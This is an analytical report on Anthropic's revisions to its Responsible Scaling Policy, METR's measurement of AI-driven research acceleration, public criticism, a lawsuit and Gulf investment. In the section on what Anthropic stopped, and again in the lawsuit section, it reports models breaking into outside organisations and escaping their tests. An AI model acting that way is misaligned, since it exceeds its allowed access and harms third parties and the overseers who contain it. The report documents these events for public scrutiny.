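Anthropic's October 2024 plans for ASL-3 included a programme against insider threats, a requirement that several people authorise access to the model weights, and decoy files that would expose a thief. But it described the plans as non-binding. After the amendment left insiders out of the standard, Anthropic could keep all these controls without promising that they would stop a skilled employee.

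The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove much. Anthropic may have changed the footnote because it was about to fail its own standard. Or its security staff may have read the standard closely for the first time, because they were about to certify that they met it, and decided that it required the wrong thing. Either way, Anthropic made the change, which it called "minor", when outsiders had the most reason to doubt its motives.

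The 2026 policy again addresses threats from insiders. For AI that can automate AI research, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security that would stop even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. Anthropic's own plan for that stage is to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour.

### The end of the unconditional pause

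Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, opens by describing the RSP as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic later said it had made this commitment regardless of whether other developers would do the same.

In version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, Anthropic split the policy into a list of its own plans as a company and a list of measures it thinks the whole industry would need to keep the risk of catastrophe low. It says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two lists can differ greatly. For example, Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate AI research, developers make it very hard even for leading states to steal a model. Its own plan is to fund and complete ambitious security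 research projects, which might or might not achieve that.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger from AI depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. Anthropic added that this situation had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge before the pledge had put it at that disadvantage.

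The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better.

### When Anthropic would still hold back

Version 3.4 has an appendix of commitments about competitors. The two that involve a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. A model that made biological weapons easier to build but did not cross that threshold would not count.

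- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" to achieve this, until and unless "we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If it has "strong evidence" that all competitors who have such models, or soon will, can make strong arguments of the same kind, it will "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors". It will delay until it can.
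- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match for the same effort or less, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but "will not necessarily delay AI development and deployment".

Anthropic has promised to wait if it is alone at the frontier or if every developer near the frontier is careful. It has made no promise for a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation it fears most and the one where it would be most tempted to cut corners.

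Anthropic would also rarely have clear evidence that it was the sole leader. Its leads on Epoch AI's index have been small, and a rival may have a better model that it hasn't released, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

The condition about the lead can also produce odd results. Suppose Anthropic is a year ahead and delays a model because it can't show that the model is safe. If a careless rival then catches up, Anthropic is free to continue, even though its own model is no safer and the world now has two dangerous models instead of one.

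Anthropic points out that these are minimum commitments. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, and under the current policy it would also "strongly consider" a pause in other cases. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. These statements may well be sincere, but they leave the decision to the people who would have to give up the money and the lead.

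### The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

The promises to delay depend on when AI starts to automate AI research, so the wording of that threshold matters a great deal. Anthropic considers it met in either of two cases:

1. Its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at "competitive costs", which it defines as within a factor of five.
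2. AI progress undergoes a "dramatic acceleration", and the likely reasons "relate to the automation of AI R&D".

The second case has two parts, and both must hold:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The comparison is with "the rate we'd expect" and also with "the fastest rate of extended progress we've observed", in both cases "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D".
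- It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", rather than to causes such as more staff or more computing power. Because of this, the trend must seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration" if it continues.

Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one year. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold in that year. "Extended" progress means progress over at least three generations of models.

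Anthropic has had to clarify this definition. Version 3.0 described compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year, which could mean that AI had doubled either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress. The difference is large, because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

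In July Anthropic also decided that AI help that only offsets a slowdown does not count toward the threshold. For example, a shortage of computing power might have halved the rate of progress, but help from AI keeps it at its old level. AI has then doubled the rate compared with what would have happened without it, yet the threshold does not apply. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace need not lead to a faster one. This is reasonable given the threshold's purpose, but it means that AI could be doing a very large share of the research before the threshold applies.

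The word "expect", by contrast, lets Anthropic act on a forecast instead of waiting for the acceleration to show up in its results. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic used the word in November 2026, when it told investors that it had met the threshold.

### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

Version 3.0 replaced the pause with two kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards against misuse, and policy. Anthropic describes these as public goals against which it will grade itself, and "not hard commitments". It may change them, though it says it will try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it. Publishing the goals is meant to give the safety teams a claim on money and staff that would otherwise go to commercial work.

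The record so far is short but fairly good. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks of the chemical and biological weapons safeguards that did at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with outsiders' findings from April to September. Anthropic had described itself as only moderately confident of success, so the goal was not trivial. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and another early goal was only to launch its ambitious security projects, which is much easier than completing them.

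Every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the dangers from all of its public models and some of its internal ones in a Risk Report. The company has to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. It also has to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. This last rule is valuable because without it, the company could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's worse one.

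Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, give final approval to each report and to any plans that follow from it. Outside review is required when the Trust asks for it, or when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. The reviewers may not own shares in Anthropic or have close personal ties to anyone there. They see nearly everything and can publish their disagreements. METR published a disagreement about the section on AI research in the August 2026 report. It had read the unredacted text and thought the public version understated how much progress had sped up, Zinner reports.

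thezvi calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". This is a little harsh, since Anthropic does bind itself to publish the reports, brief the Trust and protect employees who report violations. But those are duties to explain its decisions. They don't restrict what it may decide to build.

### What a promise made in advance is for

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred a flexible policy to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens once he hears them. The image suits the critics better, because people bind themselves in advance when they expect their later judgement to be under pressure. In 2023, with GPT-4 well ahead of Claude, anyone at Anthropic could have predicted pressure from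 competitors. The pledge would have begun to matter when a rival was "blazing ahead", in Kaplan's phrase.

Anthropic's better argument comes from what it has learned since. According to thezvi's summary of its review, the old policy led to stronger safeguards, encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and helped bring about laws in California and New York. But it did not produce agreement about how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology, and governments acted slowly. An automatic pause needs a test with a clear result, and Opus 4.6 suggests that Anthropic was running out of such tests. When the threshold is unclear, a company under pressure will probably keep concluding that it hasn't reached it.

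But doubt about the tests could equally justify a stricter rule, requiring the company to pause whenever it can't rule the danger out. Version 2.0 came close to this, since Anthropic had to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold. In 2026, Anthropic could have kept that burden of proof and accepted the delays.

The claim that a lone pause makes the world less safe is also uncertain, because the effect depends on how long the pause lasts and what rivals do in the meantime. In Gan's model of the race, one lab's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe, though by much less than a common rule would. The pledge was to pause only until the safeguards were ready. The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 did not put Anthropic out of the race, though a year-long pause in training might well have. Anthropic is right that a company far behind the frontier would have less influence.

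Defenders of the change add that an honest, modest promise is better than an impressive one that the company would break in a crisis. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, supported the change, arguing that such specific commitments had been a mistake and that ambitious goals work better. thezvi accepts that Anthropic was right to be candid but thinks the damage remains, because governments and other companies now have less reason to believe the next promise. A commenter in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive", arguing that if Anthropic had always meant to pause only on condition that others adopted equivalent policies, it could have said so in 2023.

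People who relied on the pledge had some warning that it could change, since Anthropic called the RSP a living document and has always been able to rewrite it. Under the present rules, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. Nobody at Anthropic has instructions to resist if the company later wants to loosen its commitments.

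At its strongest, Anthropic's defence supports a conditional pause, but not such narrow conditions. The company could have kept the pause as the normal rule and let the board and the Trust waive it, publicly and with reasons, when a careless rival was close behind. Its current policy contains a weaker form of this. If a comparison with rivals' models "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. That gives the trustees close to a veto over a choice that Anthropic once ruled out, although the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the comparison played a major role.

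## Has it slowed down since calling for a slowdown?

There is little public sign that Anthropic has slowed down since September 2026, when Dario Amodei asked the whole AI industry to slow down together. He made that request less than seven months after Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause alone, and he did not promise that the company would slow down by itself. Outside researchers who studied Anthropic's internal data that autumn concluded that it was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the evidence for the doubling is weaker than a single number suggests.

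### What Amodei proposed

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He urged developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. He also wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", which his critics quote in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

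The essay proposed three steps:

1. AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them.
2. The companies coordinate on how fast they advance.
3. Countries cooperate on the pace of AI worldwide.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. It can't take the other steps alone, because they require rivals to coordinate with it and governments to cooperate globally.

The only step Anthropic took alone was embedded evaluators, the one that doesn't slow anyone down. The evaluators could help companies trust each other to keep to an agreed pace.

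OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI backed Amodei's call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Trump's opposition is a serious obstacle, since an agreement between countries would need the American government to take part.

In Gan's model of the race, a rule shared by all labs does far more good than one lab's restraint, so Amodei's defenders can say he asked for what would work. But one lab's restraint still does some good in the model, so Anthropic also has a reason to slow down first.

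### The prospectus and the pledge

Six weeks after the essay, Anthropic published its prospectus. It presented a "virtuous cycle", in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, as a potential competitive advantage, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. Claude accounted for more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. By early November the prospectus also included a warning that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) definition of dramatic, AI-driven acceleration.

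Anthropic was therefore telling the public that self-improving AI might be too dangerous to pursue at all, and investors that it was one of the company's strengths. These claims could both be true, since a company has to tell investors what gives it an edge even if it wishes the edge did not exist. But investors have no reason to expect from the prospectus that Anthropic will give up that edge. In the prospectus, Anthropic says only that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose.

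Amodei went further on the day of the listing and pledged to take as long as safety requires, with no condition about competitors. Suppose Anthropic had a model that could automate AI research, could not show that the model was safe, and knew that a careless rival was a month behind. Read literally, his pledge would commit Anthropic to waiting. The RSP would not, because its promises to delay apply only when Anthropic has a clear lead or when every competitor near the frontier is careful.

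The founders control enough votes to keep the pledge if they want to. But lawyers review a prospectus line by line because investors can sue over false statements in it, and the board must approve any change to the RSP. A remark in a television interview gets no comparable review, so the written documents are a better guide to what Anthropic has bound itself to do.

### What Anthropic did stop

Anthropic had stopped some work before the essay appeared. On 23 July it halted external cybersecurity evaluations of its models, after some models broke into outside organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems. For several weeks it also paused some of its higher-risk reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. Anthropic described both measures in a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and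 security efforts*.

These pauses probably set Anthropic back somewhat, since companies rely on reinforcement learning to make models better at coding and other long tasks. But Anthropic paused only part of its training, in response to a particular failure, and it kept training and releasing new models. The Indian Express lists three unreleased ones, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October, respectively. Anthropic also launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

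Work on a model that finished training in October may well have begun before Amodei published anything, and Anthropic had not released any of the three models when the list appeared. Holding them back might be a form of caution, though there is normally a gap between training a model and selling it. Delaying release also does little to slow research, because Anthropic's own researchers were using its most capable internal model.

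OpenAI seems to have paused more of its work than Anthropic has. After Florida asked a court in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight, OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI was under more legal pressure at the time, and its own models had also caused serious incidents. Even so, one might have expected Anthropic to pause more, since it built its identity on safety.

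### METR's eleven weeks inside

The best evidence on Anthropic's speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment. METR takes no payment for such work but accepts free use of AI companies' models. It worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. Its researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training, computing power and staffing, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

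Most of the team came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table shows this judgement alongside the numbers it is based on, some of which come from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

| Estimate | Speed-up | What it compares |
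|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise the team | Progress on well-specified tasks in October 2026 and in March 2024–October 2025 |
| Trend in Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | Growth in scores after and before October 2025 |
| Anthropic's estimate in its technical document on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | Much the same, without the newest unreleased models |
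| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Depends on the method |
| Trend with other developers' models included | 1.4 times | Growth in scores across several companies |
| Informal staff polls | About 12 times | An employee's own productivity with and without the best internal model |

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability from the whole pattern of scores. This puts a 2023 model tested on easy tasks on the same scale as a 2026 model tested on hard ones. If index scores rise steadily, they form a roughly straight line over time, and a speed-up of 1.9 means the line became 1.9 times as steep.

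A steeper line doesn't mean that Claude became useful twice as fast, because the scale has no natural unit and the tests mostly cover tasks whose answers a computer or an examiner can check. Such tasks include writing a program that passes its tests, but not deciding which research project deserves a year of work. METR warns that the index could overstate the acceleration because of this focus on checkable tasks. It also warns that the index could understate the acceleration, because it has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effect on real work.

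The 95 per cent interval reflects the noise in one way of drawing the line. Other reasonable ways of drawing it give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 Anthropic would hardly have sped up. The test scores alone therefore can't establish a doubling, and METR's confidence rests partly on evidence it could not publish.

### Why the industry-wide figure is lower

Lorica doesn't explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, but Epoch AI's public scores suggest a reason. Anthropic's best score rose from 126.5 in March 2024 to 150.0 in November 2025, or about 14 points a year. It then rose to 162.5 by June 2026, or about 23 points a year, a speed-up of 1.7.

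The best score from any developer rose by about 15 points a year in the first period and 17 in the second, which is only 1.1 times as fast. Anthropic went from three points behind the leader to slightly ahead, so a good part of its acceleration was catching up. This is a rough calculation from a few models, and different end dates would change it. But it is consistent with one of METR's own caveats, that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

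The other likely reason is that METR had seen Anthropic's unreleased models, but probably not those of its rivals. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that anyone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. If OpenAI also has much better unreleased models, the industry-wide figure is too low.

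The lower figure is somewhat reassuring about the whole field, but it makes Anthropic look worse. If Anthropic has accelerated more than its rivals, it can't easily say it was only keeping up with an industry that had already sped up.

The 90 miles an hour in Amodei's comparison with a car, up from 60, matches the bottom of METR's 95 per cent interval. METR's central estimate would put the car at 114 miles an hour. However, Amodei meant the figures as an illustration, and 90 may have been a speed that Anthropic would slow to.

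METR's findings can't show whether Anthropic slowed down after the essay. METR finished its work less than seven weeks later, and a trend measured over a year would barely show such a recent change. METR did find signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration, and that other causes were probably more important in late 2025, as Lorica reports. If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace, 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7. On this simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

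Employees told METR that they still direct the research and mostly use Claude to do it faster, although there are signs that AI working alone will soon contribute more. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae. People put little effort into their answers, and making each employee 12 times as productive doesn't make the whole company 12 times as fast.

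Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, has tried to connect the two numbers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. A model improves because its developers use more computing power and because they find better methods. Only the methods have sped up, so they must have sped up by more than the total. If methods and computing power used to contribute equally, for instance, doubling the total requires methods to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
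2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of labour. A two- to threefold speed-up then needs four to nine times as much labour.
3. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster, so they need still more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is ten times as much.

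This is close to what the staff reported, but the agreement proves little. If labour mattered half as much as experiments, the second step would require a cube instead of a square, and the answer would be between eight and 27 even before the third step. Cotra says a much higher or lower figure is plausible. Her argument does show that doubling overall progress would need a very large change in how researchers work, which makes a claimed doubling more alarming if true but also somewhat harder to believe.

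The pace could also rise further. METR saw no evidence of a shortage of ideas, data or computing power that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. Cotra calculates that simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year, and thezvi thinks the trend points to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year. Both treat these as extrapolations that could fail. METR isn't confident that there are no such obstacles, because its view of them changed several times during the assessment.

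### What the public can't see

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones relied on the removed evidence. Anthropic told METR that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

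Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, replied on the day of publication in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought explaining the causes of the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster and make the risks worse.

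That is a good argument, and it fits the company's old policy of keeping most of its capabilities research unpublished. The secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and McCandlish gave commercial sensitivity as a second reason. Outsiders can't tell which reason explains a particular cut.

Outsiders could check the work without publishing sensitive details. thezvi repeats the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should ask for the full report. A second group of researchers could also read the report in confidence. For now the public has to rely on METR's word, which METR says is far from ideal for questions this important. The public could be in the same position with the embedded evaluators if Anthropic can redact their findings on similar terms.

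Anthropic still deserves credit for inviting outside evaluators from METR to measure something embarrassing, letting them publish the result two weeks before the company sold its shares, and not disputing it. The assessment was separate from the September commitment on evaluators and began before it. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, covering its position under the RSP and new safety measures, but he did not say that the company would slow down.

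### Has it crossed its own threshold?

The RSP treats a doubling in the rate of AI progress, substantially caused by AI, as a threshold. For most of the year, Anthropic and METR had disagreed about how near the threshold was.

In a February risk report, Anthropic argued that the danger from automated research was low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it replaced researchers. METR's later evidence indicated that this speedup was already happening.

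In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had made its research significantly faster. It did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR later agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In September, Anthropic's document on Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

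After METR published its assessment, Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, because progress had roughly doubled and AI was probably the main reason it was still so fast. This argument has two weak points. METR's central estimate from the index is 1.9, and the true figure could easily be lower. The RSP also requires comparing current progress with the fastest sustained progress from before AI contributed much, so if METR's baseline was unusually slow, the true ratio is smaller.

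Neither is a strong reason to say the threshold is still far off. The company can act on a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed, and it had been revising its estimate upwards for months. Zinner reports that later in November the company told investors it had met the threshold.

Crossing it does not require Anthropic to stop, because the RSP's promises to delay still depend on Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic is unlikely to have a clear lead, since OpenAI is close behind and working towards its own automated AI researcher. Anthropic would also have to know a great deal about other companies' safeguards to conclude that every competitor near the frontier is careful. So it has probably reached the point it once called dangerous and has no written duty to slow down.

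### A resignation and a joint statement

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, resigned in the same month as Amodei's essay. He warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so he had a large financial reason to stay longer. One resignation from a company of thousands is weak evidence of what the rest of the staff think. But some who stayed see the danger much as he does. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, wrote in 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. The two men seem to disagree about whether working at Anthropic makes that less likely.

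The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before the listing. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet "races to build it first". They say the company uses its safety image to court investors, staff and the public, even though it has weakened its pledges and lobbied for rules that suit it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

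The signatories disagree about almost everything else about AI. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, wants it to advance faster, while Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, which campaigns to stop it. Gary Marcus has long been sceptical of what today's AI can do, while Nate Soares thinks that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The psychologist Steven Pinker also signed, as did two Nobel laureates, several Fields medallists and a former prime minister of Nepal.

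This range makes it hard to dismiss the statement as the work of one faction. It also helps explain why the text doesn't propose a pause, a law or anything else that Anthropic could do. Accelerationists and pause campaigners can agree that a company is hypocritical, but not on whether it should go faster or slower. Some signatories also have other interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI, an Anthropic rival.

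The main charge, that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while trying to build it, is accurate, and the prospectus alone is enough to support it. The statement's claim that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is less fair. The company announced and defended the largest change, the end of the unconditional pause, though "quietly" does describe its May 2025 change to the footnote about insiders.

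Max Tegmark, who signed, goes further and calls Anthropic "the most guilty" of all AI companies on self-improving AI. He chairs the Future of Life Institute, whose index ranks Anthropic first for safety. The two judgements are compatible, because the index covers many kinds of conduct and Tegmark is talking about one. He also accuses Anthropic of warning the public while boasting privately to investors, but the boast he quotes is from one of Anthropic's public filings.

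His institute's other evidence is mixed. The institute cites a leaked 2023 investor pitch that promised a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching" and treats it as an early plan for recursive self-improvement. The phrase more likely referred to the self-criticism in constitutional AI.

Someone who shares the signatories' fears could reasonably have declined to sign, because singling out the company that discloses most may lead others to disclose less. Amodei's remark at the listing the next day, that the risks are avoidable, also works as a reply. The remark explains the company's warnings, but not why it had to be moving twice as fast when it gave them.

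Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, demands that Anthropic stop pursuing self-improving AI at once and push for binding laws that would make its competitors do the same. Anthropic would probably object to stopping before the laws exist, for the reasons it gave when it dropped its own pause.

### The lawsuit

A group of nonprofits has asked a court to stop all the leading developers together. On 12 November, a week before the listing, the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They argue that the companies are knowingly building systems they cannot reliably control and are now handing AI research over to AI, CBS News reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. They rely on California's law against unfair business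 practices and also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning harm to the public's health or comfort. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond, Hindustan Times reports.

The plaintiffs emphasize what the companies' leaders have said, including a 2025 remark by Amodei that there was a 25 per cent chance of AI leading to disaster. Such remarks help show that the companies knew of the danger, so an executive who talks about it more openly gives the plaintiffs more help. If the case goes far, company lawyers may well advise executives to say less. That would be a loss, because most of what the public knows about these risks comes from the companies.

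Judges may be reluctant to ban a whole line of research over harm that mostly hasn't happened yet, though the plaintiffs also cite incidents in which models escaped their tests. An order against all five companies would partly address Anthropic's main objection to pausing alone, but it would not bind developers in China.

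## Why did it take investment from Gulf states?

Anthropic needs huge sums to keep up its pace, and since 2025 it has taken some of that money from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), monarchies whose rulers Amodei has called dictators. He told staff that staying at the frontier would be much harder without Gulf money, and that shareholders would not get control of the technology. So far there is no sign that shareholders have gained such control. The claim that Anthropic needed the money looks weaker, because other investors soon offered more than the company had asked for.

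### The Saudi refusal

In early 2024 the people winding up FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, were selling its stake in Anthropic to repay the exchange's customers, so none of the money would go to Anthropic. FTX had paid $500 million for the stake, which was about 8 per cent of the company and by then worth more than $1 billion. Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers, and one source said its executives cited national security, CNBC reported in a story that Newsio reprinted. Anthropic's founders weren't running the sale, but they had the right to reject buyers, according to The Decoder.

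Anthropic lost no funding by refusing, since it would not have received the money anyway. The refusal also didn't exclude all Gulf investors, as a company owned by Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds (funds that invest a state's money), bought a large block of the same shares. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) says Anthropic at first ruled out the region's money on national security and moral grounds. Either its policy was narrower than that, or it made an exception for Abu Dhabi.

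### Amodei's message to staff

In July 2025 WIRED published parts of a message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* and Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* quote some of it. His argument went roughly like this:

1. The Middle East has "a truly giant amount of capital", which he put at $100 billion or more. Without access to it, Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier.
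2. Dictators would share in the profits. Amodei called this "a real downside", but thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.
3. Hosting data centres is more dangerous than selling shares. Anthropic had opposed large AI data centres in the Gulf because they would give authoritarian governments a hold on a technology that could bring military dominance. A purely financial investor gets no such hold.
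4. Anthropic had wanted a rule to stop every company from building those data centres, and it had failed to get one. Its rivals were already making deals in the region, which put it at a disadvantage. Taking passive investment would make up for some of that.
5. Anthropic should find out how much it could raise without agreeing to anything else, and hold firm if the investors asked for more.

Rivals had already turned to the Gulf. Combs (2026) reports in *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding* that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, made a major investment in OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI is also working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, on a one-gigawatt group of data centres there.

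But the rule Anthropic had wanted was about data centres, so its failure shows only that a company gives something up by keeping its data centres out of the region. It doesn't show that Gulf investment is harmless. The case for taking the money therefore depends on the argument's first and third steps, that Anthropic needed it and that shares give investors no control.

### The investments that followed

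About six weeks later, Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion funding round. Maceda's *Qatar backs US firm Anthropic's $13bln fundraise* reports that QIA confirmed the investment but not its size. The fund's motives seem to have been commercial. A person familiar with the deal told Semafor that QIA saw Anthropic as a leader in AI for business and coding, and large language models as infrastructure, like mobile networks (*Qatar invests in Anthropic's record $13B funding round*, 2025).

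Coatue, an American investment firm, and GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, led the next round in February 2026, with MGX as one of five co-leaders. MGX already held some Anthropic shares, according to Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. It bought more in May and in the public share sale in November. QIA invested in the February and May rounds, according to Darasha's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

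| Date | Deal | Gulf buyers | What they paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Sale of FTX's stake | Mubadala's company | Went to FTX's customers, not Anthropic |
| September 2025 | $13 billion round, valuing Anthropic at $183 billion | QIA | Undisclosed |
| February 2026 | $30 billion round, at $380 billion | MGX, QIA | MGX: reportedly several hundred million dollars |
| May 2026 | $65 billion round, at $965 billion | MGX, QIA | Undisclosed |
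| November 2026 | $81.3 billion public share sale | MGX | Undisclosed |

ZDNet Korea's *오일머니도 AI 눈독…앤트로픽 투자 유치 합류하나* cites Bloomberg for the February figure for MGX. Bloomberg published it before the deal closed, when investors expected a $20 billion round, so the final sum may have been larger.

The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026) also names the Abu Dhabi Investment Council among Anthropic's major backers, without saying when it invested or how much. The prospectus is unlikely to give these details, because US rules only require a company to list holders of more than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares, and the Gulf funds probably each own much less.

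### Who made $20 billion?

At the end of the first day of trading, MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic shares, a spokesperson told The National. The gain shows how much an authoritarian government's investment firm has benefited from Anthropic's success, though not all of it belongs to the state, because MGX also manages money for outside investors from Asia, Europe and North America.

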